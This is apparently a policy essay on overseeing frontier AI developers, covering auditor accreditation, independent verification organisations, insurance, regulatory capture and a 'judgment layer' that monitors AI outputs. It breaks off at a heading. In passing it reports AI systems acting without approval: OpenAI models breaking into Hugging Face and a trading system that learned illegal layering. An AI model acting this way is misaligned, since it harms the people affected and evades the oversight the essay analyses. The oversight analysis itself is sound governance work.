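Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB, a non-profit corporation, in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It registers the firms that audit American listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or bar them.

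Brundage and colleagues propose an AI version in which the government would have final approval of the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest tiers of accreditation and endorsements for particular specialties, so a firm might qualify to assess a developer's cybersecurity but not its safeguards against biological weapons.

Such a body could provide the repeat checks that Gujarat lacked before the experiment, but it wouldn't by itself change who hires the auditor. American listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to rotate auditors, but Congress left that requirement out of the law. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying AI auditors, but their plan doesn't include one.

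The PCAOB's history also shows that auditors can undermine the body that inspects them. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had altered past audit work after receiving stolen information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the people involved had moved to KPMG from the PCAOB. The inspectors of AI auditors would come from a much smaller pool of experts, so they would often know the people they were inspecting.

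Funding can cause the same problem for research on audit quality. Brundage and colleagues list AI companies among the possible funders of this research, but companies that could withdraw the money would have some influence over the results. A compulsory levy, like the fee that listed companies pay towards the PCAOB, would be safer.

*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, argues for an audit oversight board. It considers assigning auditors as well as accrediting them, and assignment is missing from the accounting model. For frontier AI, each developer could pay a levy based on its size, and the board could assign it an accredited auditor for three years. The developer could object that the auditor had a conflict of interest or poor security, but it could not pick the replacement or end the contract after a bad report.

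A drawback of assigning auditors is that a developer can't simply fire an incompetent one. The board would have to hear complaints about quality and work out which were really complaints about the findings. The EU's AI Act still uses assignment for some high-risk systems, where the Commission picks the assessor and the developer pays.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, in which private bodies would do more than audit. The government would decide what outcome it wants, license private regulators that can show they achieve it, and require companies to hire one. Each private regulator would write detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations.

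Hadfield and Clark present this as a solution to two problems, which they call the technical deficit and the democratic deficit. The first is that legislators can't turn goals into technical requirements fast enough. The second is that if industry writes the requirements instead, unelected people settle questions of value, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress. Under their plan, elected governments would keep the questions of value, and private regulators would compete to find the best methods. A private regulator of banks might, for example, build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. The same regulator could also work in several countries, with a licence from each.

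The plan depends on the government being able to tell good private regulators from bad ones. That is feasible when the outcome is common and measurable, like the rate of fraudulent transactions, one of Hadfield and Clark's examples. It is much harder for catastrophes. A private regulator so lax that its clients had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year would still have a 95% chance of a clean record after five years. The government would need to judge it on something more frequent, such as how often independent testers break through its clients' safeguards.

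If the government can't judge the quality of private regulators, competition could also make matters worse, because companies will tend to buy from the cheapest or least demanding one. Hadfield and Clark do propose government audits of the private regulators, and they accept that the model won't suit every situation. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

### The two bills in Congress

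Congress has taken up a narrower version of this idea, in which independent verification organisations (IVOs) would assess developers but would not write binding rules for them. IVOs first appeared at federal level in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July. Its sponsors developed it as part of the earlier draft's broader framework, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

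| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | The director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who picks the IVO | The developer | The developer |
| Which frontier developers need one | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years |
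| What the IVO examines | Whether the developer obeys the law and its own safety framework, and whether its safeguards are adequate | Whether the safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. A separate auditor checks that the developer follows its framework |
| How often it reports | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| How it loses its licence | It misleads the government about its methods, departs from them, loses its independence, lets them become obsolete, or verifies a model that turns out to be too risky | Mostly the same, but it can keep its licence if it found the problem and the developer failed to carry out an adequate fix that it had recommended |
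| Status | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In House committees since 23 July 2026 |

LegiScan's tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

The change to the licensing rules is an improvement. Under the June draft, an IVO could lose its licence because a developer ignored its warnings. Under the FRONTIER Act, a written warning protects the IVO, so it has a reason to record problems even if the client would rather it didn't. It may also have a reason to record every problem it can think of, which would make the serious warnings harder to notice.

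The FRONTIER Act limits the developer's influence in other ways. The IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal chance to correct a draft or negotiate over it. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

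The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This could work like Gujarat's repeat checks, but only if the Under Secretary used a different IVO and ordered some checks at random. If the Under Secretary ordered checks only when something seemed suspicious, a lenient IVO that never reported a problem might never face one.

The FRONTIER Act's safety standard has a serious weakness. It accepts a developer's precautions if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to estimate both the chance of a disaster and the value of its client's product. Honest experts' estimates could differ a hundredfold, so an IVO could be very generous to a client without writing anything a second assessor could prove false.

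An IVO would also risk little besides its licence. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only if they had clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would assess a technology that could cause billions of dollars of damage, but this protection is so broad that a merely careless IVO would not have to compensate victims.

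To get a licence, an IVO must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, although nearly all its income might come from that industry. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Those rules could guarantee each IVO a contract of several years and stop a developer from ending it early without the government's consent. The developer would still choose its IVO, but would have much less power over it afterwards. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether IVOs are independent and whether there are enough of them.

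AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help companies in court but not protect them completely. A California bill that would have shielded companies from liability failed this year.

### Insurers as auditors

The main objection to IVOs appears in an AI Frontiers article republished by the Institute for Law and AI. The article argues that because developers would typically choose and pay their IVOs, the IVOs' financial interests might conflict with high safety standards. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that undercharged a careless developer would pay for the mistake with its own capital, whereas an IVO with legal immunity would not pay for its mistakes.

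Insurers may also gain from safety investments in ways their customers do not. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses next door. The owner doesn't benefit from that added protection, but a company that insures the whole street does. An insurer of several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone.

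Supporters of IVOs reply that competition and licensing already provide the right incentives. Fathom, the non-profit behind much of the IVO legislation, says the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable in practice. Gujarat's regulator had that power over its auditors too. For catastrophic risks, a verifier's mistakes may also not become apparent until it is too late, so this reply is convincing only if the government regularly repeats the verifiers' work.

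The same delay weakens the case for insurance, because an insurer could collect premiums from a dangerous developer for years before it had to pay a claim. An insurer also can't lose more than its own capital, so one with $5 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $500 billion.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters itself. Developers of models above a certain computing threshold would have to join a programme that charged them according to their risk. The government would back its risk estimates with a much larger budget and could reward safer developers directly. But Trout notes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe, so the prospect of having to pay afterwards gives them no financial reason to prevent one.

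Insurers may not want the business, either. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, several large American insurers have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat to a lack of information, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. The market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' security. CSIS mainly discusses companies that use AI. An insurer of five or six frontier developers could study each one closely, but would have very few past claims on which to base a price.

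Freedman and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that IVOs would make insurance possible by giving insurers an independent assessment to rely on. Both have a stake in the idea, since Freedman runs Fathom and Hadfield devised regulatory markets, but they are probably right that insurers need someone to inspect developers for them.

The two proposals could therefore work together. The law could require developers to buy insurance and let the insurer choose and pay the IVO. The insurer would then lose money if the IVO's assessment was too lenient. Hartford Steam Boiler has combined insurance with inspection since 1866, though boilers exploded often enough for it to learn from many claims. For disasters too large to insure, the government would still have to choose the assessor or do the assessment itself.

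### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Preventing developers from choosing their auditors would not make every auditor independent, because people also have ties that don't involve fees. In September 2026, such ties became the subject of a political argument about METR, some of whose staff had investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left for METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

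METR's answer covers fees but not the other ties. Readers can't know whether anyone was discussing the board seat during the investigation. That doesn't show the investigation was biased, but an accredited auditor should have to disclose such ties in advance and keep the people involved off the case.

Critics also objected to some evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. That fear might make an evaluator too harsh on a developer, whereas having friends there might make them too lenient. Recusal works well enough for conflicts of interest such as a marriage or a job offer, but it would be a poor way to deal with beliefs, because banning auditors who worry about AI would exclude many of the people who have studied its risks most carefully. It makes more sense to publish the auditors'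 methods and have a team with different views repeat the work.

Strict rules on past employment could leave too few auditors. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that their field has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to testing models. Freedman and Hadfield, however, argue that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big accounting firms already have much of the necessary expertise. None of them covers everything, but the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole.

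Other proposals would make auditors less independent. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise, but they would have reasons to exaggerate faults, steal secrets or quietly agree to be lenient with each other. A White House official told Curi that the leading companies should reach a consensus on what they want, which would let them design their own oversight.

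### Which work should governments do themselves?

A public body doesn't depend on clients for business, which is one reason to give it the most sensitive work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes from other high-risk industries and recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public supervision could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security, which are already common in other industries.

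They base this division on how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information is and how expensive it is to verify a developer's claims. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen ranks high on all three. The testers may need classified knowledge, the results could help a terrorist, and a wrong answer could lead to many deaths. Checking whether managers followed their own release procedure requires less secrecy, and accounting firms already do similar work.

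The division isn't perfect. A security audit can reveal how to steal a model's weights, so it may be as sensitive as any test of the model. Private testers also sometimes have skills a government lacks.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, argues in *Assessing AI* (2025) that no single type of assessor, scope or degree of independence can achieve everything people want from AI assessments. A developer's own engineers may be the best people to search a new model for unknown faults, because they have full access and can fix what they find, but they are the wrong people to assure the public that the model is safe. An assessment therefore needs a clear purpose before anyone can decide how independent the assessor should be.

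Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in places as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. Governments that can't recruit that many experts soon could hire private testers, using money from a levy on developers. The testers would still depend on customers, but those customers would be governments that wanted to know about faults in the AI systems.

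## The arguments for two-way oversight and the danger of capture

Supporters of two-way oversight mainly argue that developers know more about their models than regulators do, that rules have to change as fast as the models, that companies disclose more when overseers reward candour, and that rules are more legitimate when the people they affect help write them. All four are reasons for overseers to work more closely with outsiders, often with the companies they oversee. Capture also arises from close contact, so anyone who accepts these arguments needs a plan for preventing it.

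### What developers know

A developer's engineers watch a model through months of training and know which tests it failed and which they skipped. A regulator who writes a rule without consulting them may ban something harmless or require a safeguard that doesn't work. Even *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how companies bend policy in their favour, calls some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable".

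Regulators who rely on companies for expertise often can't tell when the answers are slanted. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers seek expertise because they know they lack it, and that the dominant companies supplying it "are not disinterested". Those companies' interests can skew the advice even if nobody lies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more and produce the statistics. The staffer compared it to debating strategy with the military using the military's own figures.

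A regulator can reduce the problem by accepting a company's evidence without accepting its recommendations. Suppose a developer says that monitoring all internal use of its newest model would slow its research by 30%, so the rule should cover only the riskiest tenth of that use. The regulator can test the 30% estimate by running the monitoring for a week or asking a rival that already monitors everything. But whether safer research is worth a 30% slowdown is a question of values, on which the developer's engineers have no special authority.

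Rival developers won't always correct each other, since they share an interest in light rules. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence" on governments. The regulator therefore needs staff who can do the measurement themselves. *Corporations and Regulators* (2013), a game-theoretic paper on capture, also recommends that regulators do their own research. Developers know more than the regulator, which is a good reason both to take evidence from them and to hire experts who don't work for them.

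### Rules that keep up with the models

*A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for revising AI rules quickly. It draws on 49 interviews with industry leaders, policymakers and congressional staff, and an analysis of 150 AI bills in Congress. The government first chooses a policy goal, which is carried out through three parts. Government, industry and civil society groups agree on standards for evaluating AI systems. Independent auditors check companies against the standards and certify those that pass. Courts, agencies and legislatures settle who is liable for harm. The process can start with any of the three, and lessons from audits and accidents feed into the next version of the standards.

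Carvão and colleagues illustrate this with a bank's AI trading system. Regulators notice strange price swings, and an auditor finds that the system has been placing orders to move prices, trading at the distorted prices and then cancelling the original orders. This is an illegal practice called layering, which the system developed on its own while optimizing for profit. The regulator then works with industry and civil society groups to update the standards, requiring banks to test such systems for illegal techniques before using them.

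In this example, the law against layering didn't need to change, but the bank lacked a test that would have revealed the behaviour before the system started trading. This supports revising tests quickly under a stable law, a more modest and convincing idea than revising everything quickly.

Constant revision also favours whoever can attend every meeting. A company with 50 policy staff can comment on each draft, while a charity with two has to choose which ones to respond to. A committee that can tighten a standard in a month can also loosen it that quickly. Carvão and colleagues propose rotating the leadership of the standards body and dividing oversight among agencies, civil society organisations and auditors. Rotation would stop any one company from dominating, but it wouldn't stop the industry from doing so if most of the leaders came from AI companies. Carvão and colleagues also acknowledge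 that the market of auditors they rely on doesn't exist yet.

A better protection would be to make standards harder to loosen than to tighten. The overseer could add a test as soon as it discovers a new danger, but would have to publish its reasons and wait for public comments before removing one. Developers would lose some of the predictability that makes certification attractive, though the overseer could restore part of it by making non-urgent changes on a fixed date each year.

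### Rewarding candour

Companies have more reason to report their own faults if overseers treat them better for doing so. A simple repeated game shows when this reason is strong enough to make them report.

In a simple model, a developer keeps finding faults in its safeguards. In each period it can comply, by reporting the faults and paying for repairs, or evade, by hiding them. Complying earns it *R* = 3 and evading earns it *T* = 5. If the overseer detects an evasion, which happens with probability *q*, the developer earns only *P* = 1 in every later period. The developer values a payoff in the next period at a fraction *d* of the same payoff today.

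If the developer evades once, it gains *T* − *R* today. With probability *q* it also loses *R* − *P* in every later period. Since *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*), the expected loss is worth *qd*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*) today. The developer complies if the gain is no greater than the loss:

*T* − *R* ≤ *qd*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and collecting the terms in *d* gives the condition for compliance:

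*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/((*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*))

A developer that escapes detection faces the same choice again in the next period, so if evading once doesn't pay, evading repeatedly doesn't either.

With the payoffs above, the condition is *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). If the overseer detects every evasion, the developer complies as long as it values the next period at least half as much as this one. If the overseer detects only a quarter of evasions, the threshold rises to 0.8. As *q* approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1, so no developer that discounts the future at all will comply.

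*d* reflects both the developer's patience and the chance that the game will continue. Suppose each period is a year, and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance each year that a new government will abolish the overseer. Its *d* is then at most 0.7, so it will evade an overseer that detects a quarter of evasions.

The table shows what happens if that overseer changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Lowest *d* at which the developer complies |
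|---|---|
| No change (*q* = 0.25) | 0.80 |
| Make the penalty harsher, so *P* falls from 1 to 0 | 0.73 |
| Detect half of evasions instead of a quarter | 0.67 |
| Reward compliance more, so *R* rises from 3 to 4 | 0.57 |

Rewarding candour does more than increasing the penalty for cheating by the same amount, because the developer is sure to receive the reward but has only a one in four chance of suffering the penalty. The reward also gives the developer more to lose later. This is the strongest argument for rewarding candour, but it still depends on detection. If the overseer never catches anyone, it can secure compliance only by making honesty as profitable as cheating.

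A developer could also abuse leniency by reporting a stream of minor faults to earn goodwill while hiding a serious one. American aviation limits this risk by restricting who can benefit. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal, or involved an accident. An AI law could similarly reward only prompt reports of faults that the overseer hadn't already found, and make concealment a separate offence.

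### What the game leaves out

The overseer in this game is a machine that detects and punishes. Real overseers also face temptations. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss an example in which a factory and an environmental agency can each cooperate or not:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Factory complies | 100 tons of sulphur removed, at a cost of $2 million | 125 tons removed, at a cost of $4 million |
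| Factory evades | 50 tons removed, at a cost of $1 million | 75 tons removed, at a cost of $3 million |

Both sides do better when they cooperate than when neither does. But once the factory has installed an innovative cleaning process, the agency can remove even more sulphur by insisting on the legally required equipment as well. A factory that expects this won't innovate. An AI developer won't report its faults, either, if it expects the overseer to thank it for its honesty and then fine it. The overseer has to commit to leniency in advance, preferably in published rules that a new director can't quietly drop. (The factory's costs give the same thresholds as the payoffs above.)

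A government that relies on a developer's models for its own work is also unlikely to punish it permanently, and the developer knows that. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend tit-for-tat, in which the regulator punishes a company that cheats and forgives it once it cooperates again. Forgiveness keeps one mistake from ruining the relationship, but it can come too soon. In the game above, a penalty lasting one period would reduce the developer's payoff by at most 2, which is what it gained by evading. The developer would therefore evade unless it were certain to be caught and valued future payoffs as much as present ones.

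The game also assumes that the developer knows about its own faults and that the overseer never punishes an innocent company. Neither assumption is safe with AI. A developer can't report a fault it hasn't found, however generous the reward, and an overseer using new and unreliable tests will sometimes accuse honest companies. The game also leaves out competition. A developer that thinks a rival will release first has more to gain from hiding a fault that would delay its own release.

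The most serious omission is harm to everyone else. The payoffs cover only the developer's gains and losses, so late detection only delays the punishment. If the hidden fault lets someone build a biological weapon, future penalties come too late for the victims. An overseer can rely on deterrence for faults that do limited damage, but for the worst dangers it needs to check the safeguards before anyone uses the AI model.

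### Who shares in making the rules

The argument from legitimacy is that people should have a say in rules that will change their lives. The 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* applies this argument to AI. Under co-governance, ordinary people share the power to decide, have some control over the agenda and stay involved for months or years, which rules out an election or a single public consultation.

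The chapter's most impressive example is Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.3 million people that let residents decide how to spend more than 10% of its budget. Over 14,000 of them took part each year in neighbourhood meetings and larger assemblies. They negotiated priorities and, after the local legislature approved the budget, monitored how the city carried it out. The chapter reports that corruption and regulatory capture became less common.

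This is encouraging, but residents of Porto Alegre could see whether the city had paved a street, whereas few people can judge whether a model's safeguards against misuse are adequate, and the details may be too dangerous to publish. Only about 1% of the city's population took part, and a national assembly on AI would probably attract an even smaller share, with enthusiasts and lobbyists overrepresented.

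The chapter also overstates its case when it says co-governance is already under way in AI. It cites a US government request for comments on AI policy that drew 332 responses. The respondents had no power to decide anything and no continuing role, so the exercise fails the chapter's own test for co-governance.

Citizens don't need to understand a model's internals to decide some of the most important questions, such as how much risk the public should bear for faster medical research. A standing panel, chosen by lot and paid for its time, could advise on those questions with help from independent experts. Governments could let the panel put items on a regulator's agenda and require a public answer. This would be practical, though a weaker form of co-governance than Porto Alegre's, because lawmakers would probably keep the final decision.

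Legitimacy is a much weaker argument for giving developers a larger role. Co-governance shares power with citizens, and AI companies already have plenty of access to officials. The chapter describes a friendly Senate hearing in 2023 at which politicians seemed happy to let companies draft the rules. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls for rules that reflect the views of civil society, users and people affected by AI, as well as those who create it. If two-way oversight involves only the developer and the regulator, it may make the rules more accurate but no more legitimate.

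### Why cooperation and capture grow together

A study of 96 Australian regulators, which Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, found that they were more likely to cooperate with companies and avoid prosecutions when the regulators oversaw few companies, covered a single industry, had the same inspectors deal repeatedly with the same companies, and employed many inspectors who had worked in the industry.

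This result may mean that the inspectors and companies learned to trust each other because they knew they would keep meeting, as in the repeated game. It may also mean that the companies captured the inspectors. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that the same conditions encourage both. A regulator that deals with a company for years can learn how it works and reward its honesty, but it can also learn which favours the company will return.

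Frontier AI meets the first two conditions, and any overseer will be tempted to recruit from the companies because so few other people understand the models. Giving each developer a dedicated team of supervisors would add the remaining condition. Regulators traditionally prevent capture by rotating staff and limiting their discretion, but both measures also make cooperation harder, because a new inspector has no history with the company and an inspector who must enforce every rule to the letter can't reward candour.

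Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as the degree to which a regulator has come to care about a company's interests, and they don't think all of it is bad. If the regulator cares enough to stop making pointless demands, both sides can move from hostility to cooperation, and the public gains. Capture becomes harmful when the regulator stays lenient after the company has cheated. An AI overseer's friendliness is therefore a poor measure of capture. Its response the last time a developer broke a promise is more informative.

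Their remedy, tripartism, lets a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and sue or prosecute the company under the same law if the regulator won't. A company would then have to win over two overseers instead of one, and a regulator tempted to ignore a violation would know that the group could take the case to court.

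Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest example is workplace safety. A union's safety representative joins the inspector's tour, attends the meeting afterwards and receives the report. If the inspector fails to act on a dangerous machine, the representative can pursue the matter. Most Australian states had recently adopted similar reforms when Ayres and Braithwaite were writing.

The group could be captured too. They propose letting several groups compete for the seat, so that a group that grew too close to the company could be replaced by a rival. This requires more than one competent group, and they accept that tripartism fails when the weaker party has neither power nor information. They suggest that the state pay for technical advisers.

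For frontier AI, the group's right to see everything would need limits. Ayres and Braithwaite would extend that right to all of the group's members, but it would be reckless to share test results on biological weapons or plans to protect a model's weights that widely. A few vetted staff could read such material, and a court could hear disputes about it in private. Ordinary members would have to trust their representatives, so the group would be a weaker check on secret matters than on public ones.

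An aggressive group could also destroy useful cooperation by suing over every technical breach. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that all three parties will develop a "fair but firm" culture, but hope alone does not ensure this. A law could help by letting the group sue only over serious violations, and only after giving the regulator time to act.

*Corporations and Regulators* recommends strict separation between companies and regulators, transparency, and a wide distribution of regulatory power. Separation makes collusion harder, but taken literally it would also end the meetings where government testers explain faults to the engineers who can fix them. For AI, it seems better to keep those meetings and have a third party attend the important ones.

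### Evidence of capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They approached no one who was working at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts came mostly from American think tanks, universities and Congress, with a few from Europe. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good policy doesn't qualify.

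| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what policymakers know | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting is subtle because it can happen without changing any official's mind. A company can publish its own safety policy, which lawmakers may then use as a starting point for the rules. It can also frame a debate as a race with China or as a choice between safety and innovation.

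Most of those interviewed did not think that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about traditional capture, in which large companies seek strict rules to keep out small rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such rules. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies might try to capture an AI regulator to protect themselves from competition with AI. A regulator could therefore be too lenient with dangerous models and too strict with a useful medical chatbot.

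The interviews record what well-placed people noticed but don't measure how much each kind of influence changed policy. They also took place before the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so they are evidence about lawmaking there rather than about supervisors or auditors.

Newer research has similar limits. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 mechanisms that can enable capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common included attempts to shape public debate and to get around existing laws, often with the argument that regulation stifles innovation. They state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and news articles overrepresent conflict. Some regulation does stifle innovation, so a company that makes this argument isn't necessarily capturing a regulator.

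Agenda-setting by AI companies is visible in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating AI. All three support independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagree about the US government's role. Independent testing is a good idea regardless of who proposes it, but Congress may spend its time choosing between the three plans and neglect options that none of the companies likes.

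### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation provides the best-documented example of an overseer depending too much on a company. The FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check on its behalf that aircraft meet its requirements. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need a much larger staff to replace them. But Boeing pays them and controls their careers. The House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, found that the arrangement created "inherent conflicts of interest".

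The crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Business Jet Traveler reports that an authorised representative raised concerns within Boeing in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing didn't change the design adequately. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected activation. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.

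FAA staff sometimes caught the problems. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Independent experts are of little use if managers can overrule them when the company complains.

The case shows that a channel for information achieves little when the people using it have reasons to keep quiet. The representative knew about the problem and was supposed to act for the FAA, but worked for Boeing. The case doesn't prove that companies should have no part in checking their own products. Delegation had gone on for decades without disasters on this scale, and the report, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, blames Boeing's engineering and secrecy as well as the FAA.

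Tripartism might not have helped with the simulator result either. A pilots' union with full rights would have objected to the ten seconds if it had known about them, but it would have seen only what the FAA saw, and Boeing hadn't given the FAA the result. In December 2020 Congress kept the system of representatives but required the FAA to approve each one and assign them advisers from its own staff. AI companies' safety teams could have similar direct contact with an overseer, a legal duty to report serious faults, and protection from dismissal for doing so.

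### When the developer stops cooperating

Boeing's secrecy illustrates a more radical objection, that oversight that depends on a company's cooperation fails when it is most needed. *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) makes this argument about every current approach to AI governance. Companies' own safety policies depend on their cooperation by design. Sawaf argues that laws such as the EU's AI Act depend on it too, because regulators mostly see what the companies report.

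Sawaf arranges threats along a spectrum, from limited harms, such as a chatbot giving someone bad advice, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems that take serious actions no human has approved. A developer loses little by helping an overseer address limited harms. Its cooperation becomes less reliable as the threats become more severe, and at the far end the developer may not know what its system is doing.

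The repeated game supports part of this. Suppose a developer believes that a new model will put it permanently ahead of its rivals, so that hiding a fault now earns it 11 instead of 5. With a one in four chance of detection, the threshold for compliance rises from 0.80 to 0.94. Even certain detection would only lower it to 0.80. Developers are most tempted to hide faults in their most powerful models, which are probably also the most dangerous.

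Sawaf's own evidence is weaker. He cites the March 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. None did. This shows that companies can ignore a request, but it is weak evidence that they would defy a law. Banks and drug companies also supply most of the evidence that regulators use to judge them, and they usually comply because refusing is expensive. Sawaf replies that harsher penalties can't help a regulator see inside a running system. He is right, but a regulator with inspectors, logs and whistleblowers doesn't have to rely on penalties alone.

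He proposes placing a separate "judgment layer" between an AI system and its users. It would examine everything that passes in either direction, apply rules written by governments and answer to someone other than the developer. The layer would make harmful outputs harder to hide, and it would work at the speed of the system rather than on the schedule of an annual audit.

The layer wouldn't end the dependence on the developer. Somebody would still have to make sure that the developer connects every copy of the model to it, including copies that only its own researchers use. The layer's operator would also work with the same few companies every day, and capture grows under those conditions. Sawaf has not tested the design in practice.

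The useful part of his argument is that the final judgement has to be made outside the company. Most of the evidence can still come from inside, as long as the overseer can check it in a way the developer doesn't control. Leicht, a writer on AI policy, proposes a version that relies on people, in which staff from independent evaluators would work inside each frontier developer, read its internal messages and logs, question its executives and report to the government. He thinks these evaluators would learn more than officials, because engineers already know them and would talk less freely to officials.

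Leicht accepts that this familiarity could turn into capture. He argues that the danger is greater today, when developers can choose whether to let evaluators in, and calls the present arrangement "no system of governance". Evaluators with a government mandate would have less need to be friendly. He also proposes rotating them, and admits that the government would still need its own experts to oversee them.

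His argument is convincing if the mandate is secure. But because he doubts Congress will act in time, he would start with informal pressure, such as a phone call from the White House to a chief executive. A company with friends in the White House could get the next call cancelled, and its evaluators would know that. They would be more independent if a law guaranteed their access and funding.

A law could also set in advance what happens when a developer stops cooperating. If missing evidence counted as a failed test, a developer that refused to show how it had secured a model could not release the model or continue training it. The overseer would not have to prove anything was wrong, and the developer would most need to cooperate when the stakes were highest. This rule works only for models the overseer knows about, so the overseer would also need ways to find hidden ones, such as records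 from the data centres used for training and tips from employees.

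## How far current laws and agreements run both ways

No AI law in force treats missing evidence as a failed test. The closest is the European Commission's power, since 2 August 2026, to fine a developer that withholds information or refuses access to its model. The EU also gives developers the most ways to respond to regulators. California and New York mainly collect information and return little of it, while the US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements that outsiders can barely inspect.

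### The EU's code of practice

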